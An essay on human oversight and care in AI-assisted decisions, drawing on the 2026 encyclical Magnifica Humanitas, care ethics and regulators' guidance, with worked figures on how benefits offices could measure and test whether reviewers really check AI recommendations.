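In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) asks for more than protection from physical harm. The text is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital, and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

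Five of its demands apply to decisions made with AI. Someone must define who is responsible at every stage (paragraph 105). AI may support care if it leaves people's freedom and judgement intact (114). Workers need protection and a part in decisions about the technology (156). People must be able to understand and contest decisions, and others must oversee those decisions (164). The chain of responsibility must be identifiable, and the people in it must have enough time to judge (199–200).

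The pope's demands about responsibility apply to everyone from the maker of a system to the person relying on it, so they go further than the tracing condition, which a single well-informed person can satisfy. His demand for time is also stricter than the European and Californian rules, which set no minimum time for a review. But he offers principles without a procedure for applying them, so a targeting officer or a caseworker would still need to know how much time is enough.

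A secular reader can accept all five demands without accepting the theology behind them. In Catholic teaching, human worth comes from God, who created people in his image. Leo XIV presents grace and Christian humanism as the authentic way to become "more than human", in contrast to the transhumanist hope of using technology to surpass human limits. He also contrasts two biblical building projects, the tower of Babel and Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem, and even an atheist can learn about management from the second. IESE Insight's *Keeping it human in the age of AI* (2026), from a Spanish business school, explains that the builders of Babel had a single language and wanted to make a name for themselves, whereas Nehemiah gave each group a section of the work and listened to their concerns.

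The theology does matter to the argument, however, because if God gives people their worth, it doesn't depend on what they can do, and no machine can reduce it by doing more. A secular reader needs another foundation for that worth. Kant bases it on people's capacity to reason, which explains well why an employer should give reasons to a call-centre agent, but is harder to apply to a patient who has lost much of that capacity to dementia. Care ethics accounts for the patient better because it starts from the fact that everyone is vulnerable and depends on others.

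Keeping only the parts of the encyclical that look like a checklist is also risky. Suppose a government cuts disability benefits so far that claimants cannot pay for heating. Its software applies the new rule correctly, staff have time to check each case, every claimant can understand and contest the result, and a named official is responsible for each stage. The system meets the procedural demands but fails the principles of solidarity and social justice, which the encyclical also includes and which a secular reader need not discard.

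### Care as a practice

The political theorist Joan Tronto describes care as something people do as well as feel. With Berenice Fisher, she defined it as "everything we do to maintain, continue, and repair our world". She divides it into four phases, each with its own moral quality. *Caring about* someone means noticing their need, which takes attentiveness. *Caring for* them means taking responsibility for meeting it. *Care-giving* takes competence. *Care-receiving*, which other ethical theories most easily forget, takes responsiveness, or attention to how the person responds to the care.

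A caseworker might notice that a claimant's messages have become confused, decide to act and arrange a home visit. If the caseworker sends a visitor even though visitors frighten the claimant, she has shown attentiveness and responsibility but not responsiveness.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, turned Tronto's qualities into a method for judging robots. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), she asks ethicists and engineers to start by recording who does what in the practice before the robot is introduced, and how each quality appears in the work. They then describe the robot, work through the same practice with the robot in it, and compare the two before recommending changes. Their judgement depends on the setting, the people involved, and whether the robot assists someone, enables them to do something or replaces them.

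Her method avoids the mistake that Przegalinska saw in critics of AI, because the researcher must describe real care with its faults, not an ideal. But it applies only where one person responds to another's need and the two meet that need by interacting with each other. Deciding a disability claim could qualify if the official talks to the claimant, but processing a parking fine probably wouldn't.

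Many tasks combine care with mechanical work. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, distinguish activities whose point is an external result from those whose point lies largely in doing them. Driving is usually the first kind. Having a drink with a friend is the second, so sending a machine instead would defeat the purpose. Lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair is both. A machine can achieve the external result, which is to raise the patient safely at the right angle and speed. But the patient is also vulnerable during the lift and learns to trust the nurse, and that trust may later help the patient to be honest about symptoms.

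Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that people may hand the goal-directed part of care to a robot as long as it doesn't take over the rest. A nurse might operate a hoist while talking to the patient, with less strain on her back. If the hospital then decides that the hoist needs no nurse, the same machine replaces the care it used to extend.

Kimani (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, she argues that AI turns attentiveness into sensing, responsibility into oversight, competence into optimisation and responsiveness into automatic adjustment. One of her examples is a robot that detects distress in a person with dementia and responds with soothing sounds and movements. The person becomes calm, which looks like evidence of good care, but nobody has found out what caused the distress, which might have been pain.

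That is a good reason not to judge a care system by calmness alone. Kimani's account of responsiveness is harder to use as a test. She thinks it requires a carer whom the patient's suffering can affect, so every machine fails, however it is designed. It is more useful to compare what the people around the machine did before with what they do now. A robot that calms a patient gives a nurse a better chance to care if she uses the quiet to ask what was wrong, but the same robot leaves the patient without that care if managers use the quiet to cancel her visit.

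Comparing care before and after a system is introduced can mislead when the earlier care was already poor. Kimani notes that South Korea's large-scale use of companion dolls for isolated older people has been justified by severe shortages of carers. A doll may well be better than no company. But a care home could cut its staff, wait until residents were neglected, introduce robots and truthfully report an improvement. An evaluator therefore also has to ask why the earlier care was so poor and who decided to pay for robots instead of nurses. Tronto's wider work supports asking this, since she argues that politics and economics have long undervalued care.

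There is also little experience of using the method. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported that no known empirical study had followed it, despite its wide acclaim. In a Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), Landuyt has since worked on making the method practical for robot designers.

### A test for managers

At work, the person who needs care may be the employee. IESE Insight's *Keeping work human and relational in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a "relational test" for managers, adapted from the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati. Managers consider whether a tool increases workers' agency or makes them depend on something they cannot understand or challenge, what human good the added efficiency serves, and whether the tool improves trust, fairness and workers' chance to speak up. They also consider how its design treats people, for example as costs,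 sources of data or members of a community.

The accompanying checklist is more concrete. Managers should find out whether workers have more or less discretion, which contributions will become invisible, and whether saved time goes to judgement, mentoring and service or just to more tasks. Telus, a Canadian telecoms company, provides an example of why the last of the four considerations matters. It built a tool that changes call-centre workers' accents in real time. Customers might understand the workers more easily and calls might go faster, but the company is treating the way its workers speak as a defect.

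The test's main weakness is that managers assess their own work and patients take no part. Members of an insurer's claims team might trust one another, use their discretion and enjoy their jobs while denying patients care they need. A manager who sincerely believes that low premiums are the human good being served could pass the team, even though the patients would disagree.

### Comparing the proposals

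| Proposal | Who has to act | What they must secure | A bad system that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: meaningful human control | Designers, operators and their organisations | The system follows relevant human reasons, and someone understands it and can answer for it | A minister's scheme for refusing honest claimants |
| Sterz and colleagues: effective oversight | Designers, employers and overseers | The overseer has power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions | A safe care home where nobody visits |
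| Leo XIV: demands about procedure | Makers, employers and users | Responsibility at every stage, decisions people can contest and time to judge | A cruel benefits rule that staff apply correctly |
| van Wynsberghe: care ethics | Designers and ethicists | Attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness | Robots that improve on deliberate neglect |
| IESE Insight: relational test | Managers | Agency, purpose, cooperation and dignity at work | A contented team that denies patients care |

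Control and oversight mostly concern who can change an outcome. Care ethics and the relational test concern what people do for one another in reaching it, and the encyclical covers both concerns. An office that used only control and oversight as criteria could end up with a well-supervised system that nobody would want to depend on.

### Software that writes doctors' notes

Doctors spend much of their day typing, often while a patient is talking. An AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. The scribe is meant to extend care in the way defenders of AI describe, by doing the paperwork so that the doctor can look at the patient.

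If a scribe saves a doctor 45 seconds a note, she gains 15 minutes on a day with 20 patients. Her patients would not necessarily get more attention, because she could use the time for something else.

An AI scribe meets the four oversight conditions fairly well. The doctor can change the note, and because she was in the room, she knows far more than a caseworker who sees only a score. But she may not remember each conversation clearly by the time she signs the last draft of the evening. She also has less self-control if she is tired, and her intentions may change if the hospital earns more from notes that make visits look complicated.

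Tracking is a harder condition for an AI scribe to meet. Suppose a patient says he stopped taking his tablets because he couldn't afford them, and the draft records that he "did not take medication as prescribed". This is true, but the draft would be the same if he had forgotten, so it leaves out a reason that should change the treatment. The next doctor might send him reminders when he needs a cheaper drug. Kimani cites a similar concern that these tools often remove the story and emotion from conversations between patients and clinicians.

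The encyclical's demands draw attention to the patient, whom the oversight conditions mostly leave out. He should be able to read the note, have a mistake corrected, and know whether the doctor, the hospital or the vendor will deal with it. The doctor's signature alone does not give him any of that.

Care ethics helps show which part of note-writing a doctor should keep. Recording a drug dose is goal-directed, and she loses little by leaving it to software. Deciding what mattered in the conversation is part of caring for the patient, and many doctors work out what they think by writing it down. A hospital could let the software draft the history and medication list but have the doctor write the assessment herself, even if it is only two sentences. She would lose some of the time the software saves, perhaps five minutes a day.

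Managers decide how the rest of that time is used. Ten minutes a day could give one worried patient a longer visit or make room for an extra appointment. An extra appointment is not necessarily a bad use, since the person who gets it may have waited for weeks. But it would then be wrong to advertise the scribe as giving doctors more time for each patient.

### When the criteria conflict

Suppose a benefits office fully automates its decisions. Each refusal comes with a clear explanation and an easy way to appeal, and a well-trained official with enough time reviews every appeal within a week. The decisions are highly contestable, but if the office wrongly refuses 100 people and only ten appeal, even a perfect appeals process helps only those ten. The other 90 may be ill, ashamed or unable to follow the letter, and no one is responsible for noticing them.

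A caseworker who phones vulnerable claimants might find many of the 90. She could also favour people who are polite to her, or decide that she knows better than a claimant what he needs. Care ethics gives the claimant no formal way to challenge her. Contestability protects people from those who claim to care for them, but anyone who is in no state to contest a decision depends on care for protection.

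Anyone facing a consequential decision should be able to appeal to someone with the power to change it. Where people also depend on the organisation for food, shelter or treatment, someone should have a duty to look for those who haven't complained. This outreach is usually unnecessary for decisions such as parking fines.

Time to judge can conflict with responsiveness. A claimant with no food needs money today, and taking a week to reach a careful decision has the same effect as refusing her for that week. The office could pay urgent claims at once and save careful review for refusals, because it can try to recover money paid by mistake but cannot undo a week without food. It would lose some money to fraud this way, and it should account for that loss openly.

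Proving that oversight works can also harm the reviewers who provide it. An employer who wants evidence of reviewers' self-control might record how long they look at each file, or use software to check whether they seem alert. That would put them under the same kind of surveillance as the call-centre agents. Testing the office with planted errors and reporting only the overall result would be less intrusive, but it would not identify a reviewer who never reads the files.

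Care that serves claimants well can harm the caseworkers who provide it. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) argues that van Wynsberghe's framework should account for emotional labour, the effort of managing one's own feelings as part of a job. If software handles all the easy claims, caseworkers may have more time for people in distress, but they will also spend the whole day with them, without the rest that routine claims used to provide. An office that wants its staff to go on caring may have to leave them some routine claims or shorten their days.

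## How could the criteria be tested on a real system?

A benefits office can tell only indirectly whether its reviewers use their judgement, by checking how long they spend on a file, whether they correct errors, what reasons they write, how appeals end and how well they decide when the software is off. Each of these checks provides evidence about one of the proposed criteria, but managers can improve the figures without improving the reviews.

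| Observation | What it measures | How an office could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | Leave finished files open on the screen |
| Corrections of known errors | Whether reviewers know enough to spot a wrong result and have the power to change it | Test them with mistakes that anyone would notice |
| Reasons in the reviewer's own words | Whether someone can answer for the decision | Paste in stock phrases, or have a language model write them |
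| Appeals that succeed | Whether claimants can get a wrong decision changed | Discourage appeals, or settle strong ones before they count |
| Decisions with the system off | Whether reviewers still have the skill to judge its output | Give the test only to the best staff |

Time is the easiest criterion to record, but it provides the weakest evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, says the time allowed for a decision should be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and proposes comparing the median review time with the time allowed. A benefits office could measure the time needed by timing experienced staff on similar files when there is no queue. It should also look at the shortest reviews, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on half the files and a few seconds on the rest still averages about ten minutes.

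If reviewers write reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends, an auditor can check them. The auditor could take the reasons from ten files, shuffle them and ask a colleague to match each one to its file. If the colleague can't, the reasons are probably stock phrases.

A high success rate on appeal could mean that reviewers refuse claims carelessly or that the appeals panel is generous. It is also weak evidence about people who never appealed, as in the nH Predict lawsuit, so the office needs to re-examine some unchallenged refusals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a fixed share of both favourable and unfavourable decisions,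 such as 10 per cent. It also suggests regularly testing how staff decide without the system. These tests can reveal fading skills, and they measure how well staff perform alone, which the office needs to know to judge whether combining staff with the system is worthwhile.

### Two offices with the same software

Suppose two offices use the same AI system on 1,000 claims each, and every claim should be either paid or refused. The AI alone gets 900 right, and staff working without it get 850 right. Reviewers in both offices look at every recommendation.

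| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 100 | 15 | 60 |
| Correct results wrongly overturned, out of 900 | 20 | 30 |
| Decisions right in the end | 895 | 930 |
| Override rate | 3.5% | 9% |

Office A ends up with 900 + 15 − 20 = 895 correct decisions, five fewer than the AI would have made alone. Office B ends up with 900 + 60 − 30 = 930, more than either the AI or the staff would have made alone. Office A's manager could truthfully announce that the software had raised accuracy from 85 to 89.5 per cent, without mentioning that the reviewers had lowered it from the AI's 90.

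Office A's override rate is not very informative by itself. Its reviewers changed 35 results, which would have left the office with 935 correct decisions if all 35 had been errors and 865 if none had been. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, therefore treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. A rate of zero is more informative, because a reviewer who never overrides a system that makes errors is not really reviewing it.

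These results are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 23 per cent for office A's 15 corrections out of 100, and about 50 to 69 per cent for office B's 60 out of 100. Office B's reviewers are therefore almost certainly better at catching errors. It is much less clear that office A's reviewers do any harm, since the interval for their net effect runs from about 17 fewer correct decisions to 7 more. A smaller test would be even less precise. If reviewers caught 3 errors out of 20, the rate would again be 15 per cent, but the interval would be about 5 to 36 per cent.

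The totals also give every error the same weight. Suppose all 60 of office B's corrections stopped payments to people who didn't qualify, while all 30 of its wrong overrides refused payments to people who did. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the reviewers prevented 60 units of harm and caused 120. Office B would be more accurate than the AI alone but do more harm, so an office should report the two kinds of error separately.

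### Measuring reliance

Researchers have developed measures that distinguish relying on a system appropriately from merely agreeing with it. They usually record a person's own decision, show them the AI's answer and then record the final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used measures from the following pair, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

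- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

To apply these to the two offices, suppose that before seeing the AI's answers, staff are right in 780 of the 900 cases the AI gets right and in 70 of the 100 it gets wrong. They therefore disagree with the AI in 190 cases, of which the AI is right in 120 and the staff in 70.

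| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 100 of 120 (83%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 15 of 70 (21%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |

Office A's reviewers accept good advice from the AI slightly more often than office B's. But they usually defer to the AI even when they are right and it contradicts them.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from deferring too much or too little from the loss from deferring in the wrong cases. A reviewer who always knew which answer to trust would get 970 claims right, missing only the 30 in which both answers were wrong. Office A gets 75 fewer right. Its reviewers keep their own answer in only 35 disagreements, and if they had chosen those 35 perfectly, the office would have made 935 correct decisions. Deferring too often therefore accounts for 35 of the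 75 lost decisions, and overriding the AI in the wrong cases accounts for the other 40. Telling reviewers to disagree more would not help with those 40, for which they need better information or training. Office B's reviewers override slightly too often, 90 times when at most 70 overrides could be right.

The figure of 970 is probably too demanding, since a file may not contain everything a reviewer needs to know. Guo and colleagues set their benchmark at what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the information available. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out the 30 cases in which the AI and the reviewer make the same mistake, although claimants may be worst off in those cases because nobody disagrees.

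There is no established pass mark for an office. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations and about 38 per cent with them. Office A's 15 per cent looks poor by comparison and office B's 60 per cent looks good, but errors in benefit claims may be easier or harder to spot than the errors in that experiment.

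### Planting errors without harming claimants

To learn which of the AI's 1,000 real recommendations were wrong, an office would need experts to decide every claim again. Planting errors takes less work because the office already knows the right answers.

Closed claims are the safest to use for these tests. The testers change names and other identifying details, have experts agree on the right decision, and attach a wrong recommendation. The file then joins the ordinary queue, with a hidden marker that stops the result from reaching the payment system. Testers should not alter the recommendation on a live claim, even if they plan to reverse the result, because the delay could leave someone without food. Test files also take time to review, so the office should count them towards each reviewer's workload and add staff time to cover them. Otherwise, real claimants will wait longer.

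The test files also need to include correct recommendations, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting anything that looked like a test. The office also has to check the cases that reviewers never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose office B's system sent reviewers only the claims it rated as uncertain, and these contained 40 of its 100 errors. Reviewers who caught 60 per cent of the errors they saw would correct only 24, though their test results would not change.

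Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. If a tester changes an income of £500 to £5,000, the test shows whether reviewers notice typing errors, but not whether they notice when a model misjudges people with irregular work. A better test would reuse mistakes the system has made, which the office can find through appeals and audits. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful with every file, which is good for claimants, but their reviews may get worse if the office stops testing.

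Regulators already suggest such tests. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls them mystery shopping, as does *Human review*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends them only where they would not affect individuals or make reviewers' work worse.

One objection to testing is its cost. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note that good tests require expertise in running studies, and that the results may not apply in another setting. An office may also have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. As one compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running tests if its results are unclear. That would save money, but office A could easily get a clear pass on a checklist, just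 as an office can meet most of the AI Act's requirements on paper. Where someone could lose their home because of a wrong decision, even a small test is worth running first.

Monitoring can also discourage the disagreement it is meant to measure. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes such a case in Polish job centres, which introduced an algorithm for profiling unemployed people. A staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, but logging only overrides could have the same effect. An office should log agreements in the same way and make clear that it will not punish honest mistakes.

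### What evaluations of real decisions have found

Some of the best evidence from a working office comes from errors that nobody planted. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. In the highest-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

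The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

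This is encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch errors in ordinary work, when they don't know anyone is testing them. But it doesn't establish that their decisions were right, because those decisions were compared with a corrected score and not with what later happened to the child. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. Like the Colorado teams, the workers also had information besides the score, since they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records.

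An office could also copy the bail trial in Dane County, which hid the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. Comparing those cases with the rest shows how far the tool influenced the judge. According to the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge released the person without bail in 57 per cent of cases if the recommendation was hidden and 48 per cent if it was visible. When it recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 per cent of cases if the recommendation was hidden and 11 per cent if it was visible. The judge followed the tool more often when its recommendation was visible, but even then rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

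Organisations that don't run such tests may misjudge their own reviews. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. It found that a manager might carefully weigh a successful candidate's score and answers but rubber-stamp the rejection of low scorers. An average review time for all candidates would hide this difference, so a benefits office should measure refusals separately from payments.

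*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 Dutch public bodies about software that flags files for checking. Many said that a flag did not affect how staff then assessed the file, but the researchers did not check this in practice. Each body could easily test it by hiding the flag in a random half of the selected files and seeing whether staff reached different decisions.

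### Explanations and exhaustion in office B

Office B's figure of 930 is good, but it doesn't show that the office treats claimants or staff well. Suppose a woman phones to ask why the office refused her claim. The reviewer has closed hundreds of files since and doesn't remember hers, and the person answering the phone can see only a reason code. Even if the refusal is correct, no one can explain it to her.

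The office could test for this by choosing refused claims at random and asking staff to explain each one well enough for the claimant to dispute it. It could then count how often anyone managed this within a day. To find out whether staff also listen to claimants' replies, someone would have to sit in on calls or ask the claimants.

Office B's reviewers may also be working at a pace they cannot keep up. At 12 minutes a file, a reviewer gets through 35 files in seven hours, and a decision on any of them could leave a family without money. Test results could stay excellent for months while reviewers sleep badly and look for other jobs, then fall when the most experienced ones leave. The EDPS suggests limiting the workload on each shift, rotating staff between tasks and giving them breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. If the office relied on sick leave and resignations to detect the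 problem, it would find out late. It could find out much earlier by regularly asking reviewers about their work and letting them reply to someone other than their manager.

Many of the errors that reviewers catch may be avoidable. The EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. On these figures, withdrawing office B's system would be a mistake, since staff alone would make 80 fewer correct decisions. But if reviewers keep correcting the same kind of error, the office should have the developers fix it, which would also give reviewers more time for the remaining claims.
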